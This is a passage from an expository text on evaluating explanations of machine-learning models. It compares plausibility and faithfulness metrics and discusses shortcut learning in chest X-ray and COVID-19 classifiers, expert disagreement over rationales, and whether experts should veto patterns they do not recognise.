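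Plausibility scores compare the words a method highlights with the words the expert marked. Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words that both marked, divided by the number that either marked. For "shadow in left lung" it is 4/5, or 0.8, and DeYoung and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a match. Token F1 combines precision, the share of highlighted words that the expert also marked (4/4), with recall, the share of the expert's words that the method found (4/5). Here F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8), or 0.89. "Portable scan" scores zero on both IOU and F1.

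Some methods give every word a number instead of choosing a set. For these, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the expert's words all rank first and falls as other words rank above them. If a method ranks "Portable" and "scan" first and the expert's five words next, the precision at each of the expert's words is 1/3, 2/4, 3/5, 4/6 and 5/7. The average, a standard estimate of the area, is 0.56.

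Faithfulness scores need no expert. They come from running the model again on parts of the sentence:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

x is the whole sentence, r is the highlighted words, and m is the model's probability for the answer it originally gave. If an explanation is faithful, the model relied on the highlighted words, so removing them should lower that probability a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should hardly lower it (low sufficiency). The probabilities in the table are invented to fit a model that relies on the scanner.

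| | "shadow in left lung" | "Portable scan" |
|---|---|---|
| IOU with the expert | 0.80 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Probability without the highlighted words | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Probability from the highlighted words alone | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The faithfulness scores also have problems. Deleting words leaves fragments such as "Portable scan shows dense", so these scores, like interventional Shapley values, depend on how the model handles unrealistic inputs. Redundancy can distort them too. If the note also said "bedside film", the model could rely on that phrase once "Portable scan" was deleted, and comprehensiveness would be near zero even though the model had used the deleted words. Deletion tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg describe but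 don't endorse. Rawal and colleagues point out that an analyst can define the alterations so that the test repeats the calculation inside SHAP or LIME, which gives that method a perfect score.

For these reasons a faithfulness score is an estimate. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never exist, because an explanation simplifies the model and must depart from it on some inputs. They object to the habit of discarding a method after one counterexample, and would rather researchers measure how faithful the method is for a particular task or kind of input.

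### The case against grading explanations by agreement

When a model uses the wrong evidence, a faithful explanation has to show that evidence, so an expert will find it implausible. An unfaithful explanation may show the evidence the expert would have used, and the expert will approve. Grading by agreement with experts then favors the unfaithful explanation, even though the model has a fault that someone needs to find. In the table, "shadow in left lung" scores 0.89 and "Portable scan" scores 0. Likewise, a method that wrongly reported that asthma raised the pneumonia network's risk score would have satisfied the doctors, and nobody would have looked for the asthma rule.

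Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful by looking at it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also exclude comparisons with human-marked evidence, because people mark evidence for the right answer, but an explanation has to be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong.

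They also exclude the seemingly more practical test of whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. They imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the heat map looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, but every heat map would misreport what the model relied on. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

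Some models ignore the evidence an expert would use. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, studied how vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, handle chest X-rays. They hid each X-ray patch by patch, recorded which patches changed the answer, and compared the results with the models' heat maps. They counted a heat map as faithful only if the model used the image at all and the map highlighted the regions that changed the answer when hidden. None of the vision-language models met both conditions. One of them, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so even a heat map that matched a radiologist's markings perfectly would have revealed almost nothing about where its answer came from.

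Measuring agreement with experts is legitimate as long as nobody mistakes it for faithfulness. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) measures whether explanations use the units in which experts think. A surgeon thinks about organs and a cosmologist about voids and clusters of matter, whereas many explanation methods assign importance to single pixels. The benchmark scores the groups of pixels or words that a method produces. Where experts have marked their own groups, the score for each of the method's groups is its highest IOU with any expert group. Each pixel or word then gets the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if there are none, and the final score is the average over all pixels or words in the input. In the radiology note, the single group "shadow in left lung" has an IOU of 0.8. Four of the eight words get 0.8 and the other four get 0, so the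 final score is 0.4.

Jin and colleagues tested common explanation methods on six datasets from cosmology, psychology and medicine, and found that the methods' groups matched the experts' groups poorly. The formula for scoring the match uses the groups and the input but not the model. A low score is therefore a good reason to present the explanation differently, but it isn't evidence that the model is faulty or that the explanation misdescribes it.

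### One reference for several models

A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best one. These models may rely on different evidence, and explanations are one way to tell them apart. Rawal and colleagues argue that scoring explanations against a fixed reference undermines this use. If the reference for a patient is the same for every model, a method scores best by giving the same explanation for every model. For the radiology note, the expert's five words would be the reference both for a model that relied on the lung and for one that relied on the scanner.

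Several common scores treat a linear model's coefficients as the true explanation but compare only the top features, their order and their signs, so an explanation can get full marks even if it misstates the features' relative weights. For example, suppose two linear models make similar predictions from two features, X₁ and X₂. The coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3 in one model and 0.5 and 0.3 in the other, so X₁ has about 2.3 times the weight of X₂ in the first and 1.7 times in the second. Because X₁ comes first and both coefficients are positive in each model, any explanation that gives X₁ a larger positive number than X₂ gets full marks for either model, whether the numbers are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01.

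The example is narrower than the argument it supports. In the example, the reference changes with the model, from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.3), but the scores don't reflect the change because they don't depend on the size of the numbers. Comparing the numbers directly would reveal it. An expert rationale is more seriously limited because it stays the same when the model changes, and a more precise score cannot fix that.

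In their survey of faithfulness tests, Jacovi and Goldberg found several that contradict Rawal and colleagues' principle by assuming that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that explains the two models differently must be unfaithful. Applied to the radiology note, such a test would fail a method for correctly reporting that one model relies on the lung and the other on the scanner. That difference would matter as soon as a hospital began to use portable scanners for everybody, so Rawal and colleagues' principle is better for anyone choosing a model to deploy.

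Rawal and colleagues' own test, AXE, uses neither an expert's answer nor altered inputs. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases in the dataset most similar to the patient on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for those cases to predict its output for the patient. The more often these predictions are correct, the better the explanation scores. They tried AXE on deliberately disguised models, which discriminate against real people but not on the artificial inputs that methods such as LIME generate. AXE identified the false explanations every time.

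However, AXE, like observational Shapley values, cannot tell apart two features that are always equal. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the features an explanation identifies as important.

### When agreement is evidence about the model

An expert's opinion is still useful once an analyst has established by other means, such as deleting inputs, that an explanation is faithful. If the expert then objects to the evidence in the explanation, the objection applies to the model itself. Either the model is using poor evidence or the expert is mistaken about the subject, and the analyst learns something in both cases. For example, a radiologist would reject the explanation "Portable scan", which would suggest that the model is using poor evidence.

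A study of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a genetic heart disease that can cause sudden death, allows a rough test of this reply. In *Disease Progression of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, Pičulin, Smole and colleagues (2022) used records of 2,318 people from a long-running clinical programme in Florence to develop models that predict how six clinical measures would change over ten years. They explained the predictions with SHAP. Thirteen experts, with 16 years of experience on average, then studied ten patients. The experts predicted the same changes on a scale from −3 to 3 and judged whether statements drawn from the explanations were true.

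| Measure | Model's mean error | Experts' mean error | Agreement with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of symptoms (NYHA class) | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Left ventricle diameter, filled | 0.80 | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| Ejection fraction | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.49 |
| Left atrium volume | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.48 |
| Left ventricle diameter, contracted | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Left atrium diameter | 1.70 | 1.69 | 0.36 |

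The experts agreed least with the explanations for left atrium diameter, where the model made its largest errors and did not beat them. They agreed most with those for symptoms, where the model was most accurate. This pattern fits the reply but is weak evidence for it. The model did worse than the individual experts on left atrium diameter by only 0.01, on ten patients. In the team's cross-validation on the full dataset, it improved more over guessing the average on that measure than on any other. The experts' own predictions were also worst for left atrium diameter, so the low agreement could mean that the measure is hard for everybody to predict. For the contracted left ventricle, the model's error was half that of the experts, yet on average they accepted fewer than half of the statements about it.

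The statements were ambiguous. In one example, the current value of a measure "will cause" it to decrease. A cardiologist can reject this as a medical claim even if the model does use the value that way. Pičulin and colleagues give three possible reasons for disagreement where the model was more accurate than the experts: the explanation was wrong, it showed a relationship that nobody had documented, or the experts found such statements hard to judge. Because the explanation may have been wrong, the study doesn't meet the reply's main condition of independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

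Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran a much larger test, with 303,768 decisions for each of two models. The models were trained on X-rays from one American hospital and tested on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. To check whether each heat map fell on the chest, the team divided the share of the map's weight inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. An evenly spread map scores 1, and a map with 93% of its weight on a chest that fills 60% of the image scores 1.55.

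If correct decisions tended to come with plausible heat maps, doctors could use the maps to catch errors. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false. At the original hospital, the heat-map score separated true findings from false ones about as well as chance, with AUCs of 0.484 and 0.524. The models' confidence separated them better, with AUCs of 0.646 and 0.660. Adding the heat-map score to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUC by more than about 0.01 at any hospital.

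For one of the models, the relationship changed direction between hospitals. At the original hospital, among decisions made with similar confidence, those with maps concentrated on the chest were wrong slightly more often. In Hanoi they were right more often, so an error detector calibrated at the original hospital performed worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them. Keeping the half of that model's Hanoi findings with the highest confidence lowered the share of false findings from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50%.

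Resetting a model's final layer to random values changed the maps completely, so the maps did depend on the models. But this is a minimal check of faithfulness. The plausibility score is also crude, since a heat map on a healthy lung counts as plausible even if the disease is in the other lung. The result mainly rules out using such a score to flag individual cases. A doctor who sees hundreds of maps that all highlight a scanner label can still conclude that the model has a general fault.

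In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement with experts can test an explanation if someone first confirms that the model uses the experts' evidence. They kept only the X-ray questions for which they had verified that the region marked by experts caused the model's answer. On those questions, a faithful explanation should identify the experts' region, but existing methods often failed to find it. Because the test covers only cases in which the model uses the experts' evidence, it cannot measure how well a method exposes a model's use of bad evidence.

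### Whose agreement counts

Researchers who score agreement usually assume there is one expert rationale to agree with. DeYoung and colleagues measured how consistently people marked the same passages, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles to 0.85 for fact-checking. Doctors marked the reports of clinical trials, and the team expected high agreement because of their expertise but did not collect the repeated markings needed to check.

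When experts disagree, someone has to choose how to combine their rationales, and the choice can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose two of three radiologists mark only "dense shadow" in a note, and the third marks "dense shadow in left lung". A majority vote keeps two words, and the union of all three rationales keeps five. An explanation that highlights only "dense shadow" has an IOU of 1 with the majority rationale and 0.4 with the union, while one that highlights all five words has IOUs of 0.4 and 1. A soft rationale instead weights each word by the share of radiologists who marked it, so "dense" and "shadow" each get 1 and the other three words each get a third.

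*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in hate-speech detection, where annotators' backgrounds and values affect what they find offensive. The English dataset has about 20,000 posts with three annotators each, and the Portuguese one has 7,000 comments about Brazilian politicians, each marked by two experts. Agreement on the rationales, the words that annotators marked, was 0.49 for the English posts and 0.62 for the Portuguese comments, by a measure similar to kappa. The team trained models to pay attention to these words, using majority, union, soft or randomly sampled rationales as the target.

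The ranking of the models depended heavily on which score was used. Under one training method on the English posts, the model trained on majority rationales had an IOU-based score of 0.14, against 0.50 for the model trained on the union. On the area under the precision-recall curve, which uses the full ranking of the words, the majority model scored 0.75 and the union model 0.24. The majority model also had the highest comprehensiveness, a test of faithfulness, of all the English models shown, at 0.48. Anyone choosing between the two models by the IOU-based score would therefore have rejected the more faithful one on this test.

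A model trained on randomly sampled words got the highest IOU-based score on the English posts, 0.56, compared with 0.54 for the same method trained on majority rationales. On the Portuguese comments, majority rationales scored much higher than random words, 0.72 to 0.37, so the English result may be peculiar to that dataset, especially since the team used a single random seed. It still shows that a high overlap score doesn't guarantee that a model has learned anything from the people whose rationales it matches.

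In medicine, experts can also disagree with a score meant to reflect expert judgment. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared the heat maps of four vision-language models with regions that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays. The New Indian Express reports that MAIRA-2's heat maps overlapped most with the marked regions, but the two radiologists who looked at the heat maps rated another model, MedGemma, more highly. The researchers suggest that radiologists need to see the area around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends, so a broad heat map can be more useful than one that fits the lesion tightly.

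A heat map can also overlap well with the radiologists' regions even if it barely depends on the patient's X-ray. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news report on the same audit, adds that on typical cases the models' heat maps matched those regions no better than templates built from averaged anatomy, which show where a disease usually occurs regardless of the image. The locations MAIRA-2 and MedGemma gave for findings depended on the particular X-ray only in unusual cases. The reader study covered 124 cases but had only two radiologists, so it cannot show whether radiologists in general would prefer MedGemma.

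Expert markings also depend on how they were collected. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) describes a benchmark with 984 reference boxes, each drawn by one radiologist who had first seen a keyword for the finding. The boxes therefore show where a radiologist looks once the diagnosis is known, which may differ from what a radiologist would notice unprompted. People's accounts of their own judgements are generally unreliable too. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. An expert's rationale is best read as a statement of what counts as good evidence. It can guide decisions about what a model should use, even if it doesn't record how the expert reached the diagnosis.

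### Written reasons from language models

A language model can write its explanation in the vocabulary of whatever field the question comes from, which makes it easy to sound plausible. Wang describes a system in which one component predicts an answer and another writes reasons for it afterwards. Such a system could be accurate, and experts could find every reason convincing, even though the reasons played no part in the prediction. Expert approval is therefore evidence that the system writes good reasons, but not that those reasons produced the answer. Wang's subject is language models that explain human decisions, so an explanation could also describe the model's own calculation correctly and still be wrong about why the person chose as they did.

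*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measures the gap between reasons and answers in eight vision-language models. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each of a set of photographs paired with a question or statement. They gave the model both versions and checked how much its answer probabilities changed and whether its written reasons mentioned the object. If the reasons are faithful, the model should more often mention objects whose removal changes the answer a lot than objects whose removal changes it little.

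The size of the change is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the probabilities of four answers go from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the change is (0.4 + 0.4) / 2, or 0.4. The main score is the correlation between this number and whether the reasons mention the object. A simpler score counts a failure only when the preferred answer changes and the reasons omit the object. This score is too lenient because a model whose answer changes in 10% of cases would score 0.9 even if it never mentioned the object.

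The models' written reasons did not reliably reflect which objects affected their answers. They could omit an object whose removal strongly changed the answer and mention one whose removal hardly mattered. Reasons written after the answer matched these effects better than step-by-step reasoning written before it. This is surprising, because only the earlier reasoning could have influenced the answer.

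The test has some measurement error. In a manual check of 141 examples, the edit and its description were correct in 88%, and the automatic judgement of whether the reasons mentioned the object was correct in 92%. Reprocessing the image with the editor without removing anything changed the answers less, so editing artefacts alone don't explain the main result. The test also gives credit for any mention of the object, even if what the model writes about it is false. The images are everyday photographs, so the figures don't transfer directly to radiology or other specialist fields. The method could be used in radiology if someone can remove a finding from a scan convincingly enough for the model to process the edited scan as it would a real one.

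## Predictive patterns that experts reject

An expert who accepts that a model uses a feature may still object that it shouldn't. The usual reply, that the feature improves accuracy on unseen test cases, is weak when those cases come from the same source as the training cases, because an accident of data collection will help the model on both. A radiographer will know that their hospital used one scanner for its sickest patients and plans to replace it next year, even though this may not be recorded in the dataset. Such knowledge is the main reason to side with experts against a pattern that predicts well.

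### Shortcuts, confounding, leakage and stand-ins

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but not where the model will be used. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a hip fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner. The scanner doesn't cause the fracture, so the pattern is useless in a hospital that has only one scanner. Adebayo and colleagues call such features spurious signals, and they accept that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

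We can know that confounding produced a misleading link without knowing where that link will stop predicting outcomes. If treatment explains the asthma pattern, for example, the link will hold at every hospital that treats asthmatics the same way.

Leakage occurs when a feature records the outcome. Suppose a model for detecting pneumonia uses each patient's drug list, including antibiotics that a doctor prescribed after the diagnosis. The model will score very well in testing but be useless for new patients, who have no prescription yet.

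Other features don't cause the outcome but reliably accompany something that does. Blood urea, for example, is mainly a sign of kidney failure rather than a danger in itself, but that link holds at every hospital. A model can safely use such a feature as long as its link to the real cause holds wherever the model is used.

### COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many took their positive images from one archive and their negatives from another, so any difference between the archives, medical or not, predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned.

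Their first dataset copied the earlier design, combining 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital with a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites, which supplied the positive cases. For a fairer comparison, the second dataset used 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images from two archives in the same region of Spain. The main network was a standard design already trained to classify everyday photographs, which the team then trained to recognise COVID-19 and 14 other chest findings. They never split one patient's X-rays between training and testing, so the network couldn't gain accuracy by recognising patients.

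DeGrave and colleagues found that the first network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the archives used in training, but only 0.76 on the Spanish images. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The AUC of the network trained on the Spanish data fell further, from 0.995 to 0.70, although all its training images came from one region.

The team considered other explanations for the fall. Simpler models did no better at new hospitals. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive without visible lung disease. But the gap remained when the team counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

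Heat maps then showed which regions mattered to the predictions. Some were in the lungs, but others were the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Radiologists don't routinely use those other regions to look for COVID-19. The maps also highlighted arrows and other annotations found only in the collection taken from papers and websites. Relying on an arrow comes close to leakage, because somebody probably drew it to mark a finding they already knew about.

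To check the heat maps, DeGrave and colleagues altered the X-rays. When they gave one negative image the side marker from a positive image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even (log odds of −13.86 and −0.01). Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. The predicted probability rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%, but the diagnosis was still negative.

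The team inferred that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. About half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the rest probably depended on how patients were positioned, but no experiment measured how much.

Some medical image models still have faults of this kind. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested LLaVA-RAD in 2026 and found that it hardly needed the X-ray. Its shortcut must lie in the question or in common patterns in its training data, so searching the image for suspicious regions would not find it.

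### Turning an objection into evidence

The simplest test is to run the model, without retraining, on labelled cases from a place where the suspected link should be absent. For example, if the expert suspects that the model relies on the side markers in X-rays, the new cases should come from a hospital that uses different markers. The analyst compares accuracy at the two sites, then checks whether any drop has another cause, such as a different definition of the disease.

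A fall in accuracy at a new site doesn't identify the feature responsible. A model that stays accurate may still be relying on a shortcut that also works at the new site. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in positioning between positive and negative patients in both of their datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex at unfamiliar hospitals. If more men than women tested positive at both sites, a network could gain accuracy at both without detecting any disease.

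Altering the feature tests the model more directly. The analyst changes only that feature, runs the model again and compares the effect with that of random changes of the same size. Adding the feature is as useful as removing it. Adebayo and colleagues define a "spurious score" by adding the feature to cases that lack it and that the model doesn't assign to the class associated with it. The score is the share of these cases that the model then assigns to that class. A score near 1 means that adding the feature is almost always enough to change the model's answer.

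*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) used a similar test on a network that classifies photographs. Adding an unrelated object, property or activity to an image made the network less likely to recognise the real subject and more likely to report one that wasn't there.

This test shows which features the model uses, but not whether it should use them, since adding a real tumour to a scan should also change the output. Redundant features and unrealistic inputs can also distort the results, as they can in deletion tests of faithfulness.

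If the expert suspects that treatment explains the pattern, the analyst can compare patients who received the same treatment. The pneumonia researchers worried that pregnant women might look low-risk because of the treatment they received. The table gives invented death rates for women of similar age.

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant | 40 of 800 (5%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |
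| Not pregnant | 4 of 100 (4%) | 108 of 900 (12%) | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) |

Pregnant women die less often overall because most of them received intensive care, but they die more often within each treatment group. This pattern would support the expert's objection.

However, the comparison assumes that women who received the same care were equally ill. Doctors might send pregnant women to intensive care as a precaution, but other women only when they are close to death. The pregnant women in intensive care would then have been healthier when they arrived, and pregnancy could look protective even if it was harmful. The comparison also gives no information about untreated women if the records contain none.

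Another approach is to trace how the feature got into the data, including who entered it, when, and what a blank or a zero means. A value entered after the diagnosis suggests leakage. For images, DeGrave and colleagues averaged the images in each archive. Anything that usually appears in the same place remains visible in the average, and the side markers and edges differed between archives.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* automates part of this search. Its "detectives" are networks that each test for one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive X-rays from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an openly available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Inspecting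 a dataset can show that a shortcut is available, but to find out whether a particular model has learned it, the analyst has to alter the feature and run the model.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Most of these tests require someone to already suspect a particular shortcut. Explanations would be more valuable if they could also reveal shortcuts that nobody had thought of, and two studies by overlapping teams tested whether they can.

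Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in a set of training photographs against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network trained on them classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal. Heat maps correctly highlighted the background. The team also asked 54 people, acting as quality testers, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend various dog-breed models for sale. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with three kinds of heat map. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway.

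The 2022 study made the task harder by not telling some participants what to look for. The team planted one of three signals in the training images: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. In one task, the tag appeared on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Models counted as faulty if their spurious score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal.

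The team scored the visual similarity of heat maps, with 1 meaning identical. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against a map of the tag alone, so someone who already suspected that the model relied on the tag could have confirmed the suspicion. But the maps of the sound model, which didn't rely on the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. An expert who saw the tag highlighted might therefore have rejected a good model. No heat-map method reliably revealed the blur.

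A person who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On these, the similarity between the faulty model's maps and the sound model's maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for a fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps did not reveal the fault. On their scale, scores below 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three methods did produce different maps for the two models. But a difference doesn't show what is wrong, and someone examining a single model has no sound version to compare it with.

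The team also asked 200 people to rate, on the same five-point scale, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The team warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
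|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The only group that leaned towards rejecting the faulty model had received both a warning and scores for named concepts. These scores measure how much a model depends on concepts that the user defines, so somebody has to think of the tag first. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the median for the faulty model to 3, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation, so they created some doubt but not a clear rejection. The participants were not judging images from their own profession, and a radiologist might see sooner that a hospital tag is irrelevant.

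*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown spurious correlations, and proposed a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. But a person may not notice evidence of a fault in a method's output.

Newer methods try to make the evidence easier to notice by summarising many explanations or a whole class. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) starts with explanations that mark which moments of a recording influenced a prediction. Software then finds sounds that recur in those moments, and a person reviews the resulting list. In datasets where the team controlled which sounds occurred together, the method reliably found the shortcuts, including one model's use of laughter to predict applause. The reviewer doesn't need to suspect laughter beforehand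 but still has to judge whether it is a legitimate clue, as it might be at a comedy club.

*DEXTER* (2025) produces images and written explanations of what a vision model associates with a class. For one model's "dog sled" class, none of the five most important features included a sled. Anyone who knows what a dog sled is can see the problem, but spotting a similar one in a specialist subject would require a reviewer who knows that subject well.

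### A cancer rule that a radiologist called risky

Patterns are harder to judge when they involve features that experts use themselves than when they involve hospital tags or arrows, which are easy to reject once found. In *Prototype internet consultation system for radiologists* (1998), Kovalerchuk, Ruiz and colleagues searched 156 mammography cases, 77 of them malignant, for rules about calcifications, small calcium deposits that can indicate breast cancer. One rule classified a case as malignant if it had more than 30 calcifications of moderate density occupying more than 5 cubic centimetres. The rule was 100% accurate on test cases, but the team's radiologist, James Ruiz, said it "might have promise, but I would consider it risky".

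The team had also worked out Ruiz's own rules by interview. Eleven yes-or-no features allow 2,048 combinations, too many to ask about one by one. The interviewers assumed that adding a sign of cancer never makes a case less suspicious, so they could infer the answers for many combinations from a single answer and needed about 40 questions.

Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, report that the data-mined rule had no counterpart among Ruiz's interview rules. In her rules, a large volume of calcifications needed support from another sign, such as their appearance or a change since the last examination. Irregular shape alone made the appearance suspicious, but density counted only if the calcifications also varied markedly in both size and density. The data-mined rule doesn't include shape or variation.

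The lack of a counterpart is weak evidence against the rule, because the interview didn't capture everything Ruiz knew. In a test on 30 cases, the interview rules matched Ruiz's diagnoses in only 18. The other 12 diagnoses depended on features outside the eleven.

The perfect score is also weak evidence for the rule. Kovalerchuk and colleagues don't say how many test cases fitted it. They report 92.86% accuracy for another rule, which Ruiz said he would trust. Getting 13 cases right out of 14 would give that figure. If the disputed rule had also covered 14 cases, all malignant, the true share of malignant cases among those that fit it could still be as low as 81% at the usual 95% confidence level. A program that tries many combinations will also find some that fit by luck.

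Almost half of the cases in the study were malignant, far more than in routine screening. Suppose the rule applies to 30% of malignant cases and 2% of benign ones. It would be right about 94% of the time in a group where 49% of cases are malignant, but only 62.5% of the time in a group where 10% are, even though its link to cancer had not changed.

Researchers could settle the dispute by applying the rule, with its thresholds unchanged, to new cases from other hospitals, using biopsies or long follow-up to establish which were malignant. Among the cases that fit the rule, they would then compare those with irregular shapes to those without. If cancer were equally common in both groups, Ruiz's extra condition would be unnecessary for these patients. If cancer were common only in the irregular group, the data-mined rule would have worked because large volumes and irregular shapes tended to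 occur together in the original 156 cases.

*Validation of Results from Knowledge Discovery* (2010) followed a similar plan for a different sign of breast cancer. A program found 80 distinct rules in records of 62,219 abnormalities, and a radiologist reviewed every rule. The researchers then set out to test the link between dense breast masses and cancer in an independent dataset.

Whether the calcification rule is acceptable would also depend on what a doctor did with it. A rule that is right 62.5% of the time could justify ordering a biopsy but would be a poor reason to tell a patient that she has cancer. Ruiz's rules have separate conclusions for "highly suspicious for malignancy" and "biopsy is recommended", while the data-mined rule's only conclusion is "malignant". Ruiz might have accepted the same pattern as a reason for a biopsy.

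## Valid patterns that experts do not recognise

A rule that experts distrust, like the calcification rule that worried Ruiz, can be correct. Specialists see a limited number of cases and can weigh only a few features at once, while a program can compare thousands of combinations. People often turn to machine learning to find relations that specialists have missed, and those relations would be lost if specialists could veto every pattern they didn't recognise.

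### Rules that nobody can follow and rules that make no sense

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate two complaints about models that people often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them in their head to predict its output. This becomes harder as a model takes in more variables, and harder still if its output jumps suddenly or goes up and down as an input rises.

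A model is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but can't think of a sensible reason for them. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which a marketer chooses which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast. The rule is easy to apply, but no one could say what fruit has to do with shoes. A Shapley value wouldn't explain the connection, because it would only measure how many points the fruit contributed.

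Selbst and Barocas distinguish "nonintuitive" results from "counterintuitive" ones, which contradict an expectation. The asthma rule was counterintuitive because the doctors already believed that asthma was dangerous, and they could suggest what the records had left out. Someone who finds the fruit rule absurd has no competing belief about fruit and shoes, so their objection is much less informative.

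Selbst and Barocas argue against relying on intuition to assess a model's rules. People usually want an explanation so that they can judge whether a decision was justified, but an explanation only describes how the model reached its output. Readers have to judge for themselves, mostly by asking whether the rule seems sensible. Selbst and Barocas accept that this catches obviously bad rules. But machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns that nobody had imagined, and these are "not obviously right or wrong, but simply strange". Anyone who rejects every strange pattern will therefore reject real discoveries as well as coincidences.

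Critics might reply that models should use only causes. Selbst and Barocas answer that real causes can be as surprising as any correlation, especially in human behaviour, and that familiar causal stories can be false. They are right that causal models need not be intuitive, but they overstate their case when they add that the only advantage of such models would be more reliable predictions. A doctor can also use causal knowledge to work out what will happen if the treatment changes, which the pneumonia records could not show.

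One proposal is for developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under, instead of relying on intuition. A hospital could have learned from such a record that the pneumonia data contained only inpatients. But the record can't show that a particular pattern is real, since careful people also find false patterns.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

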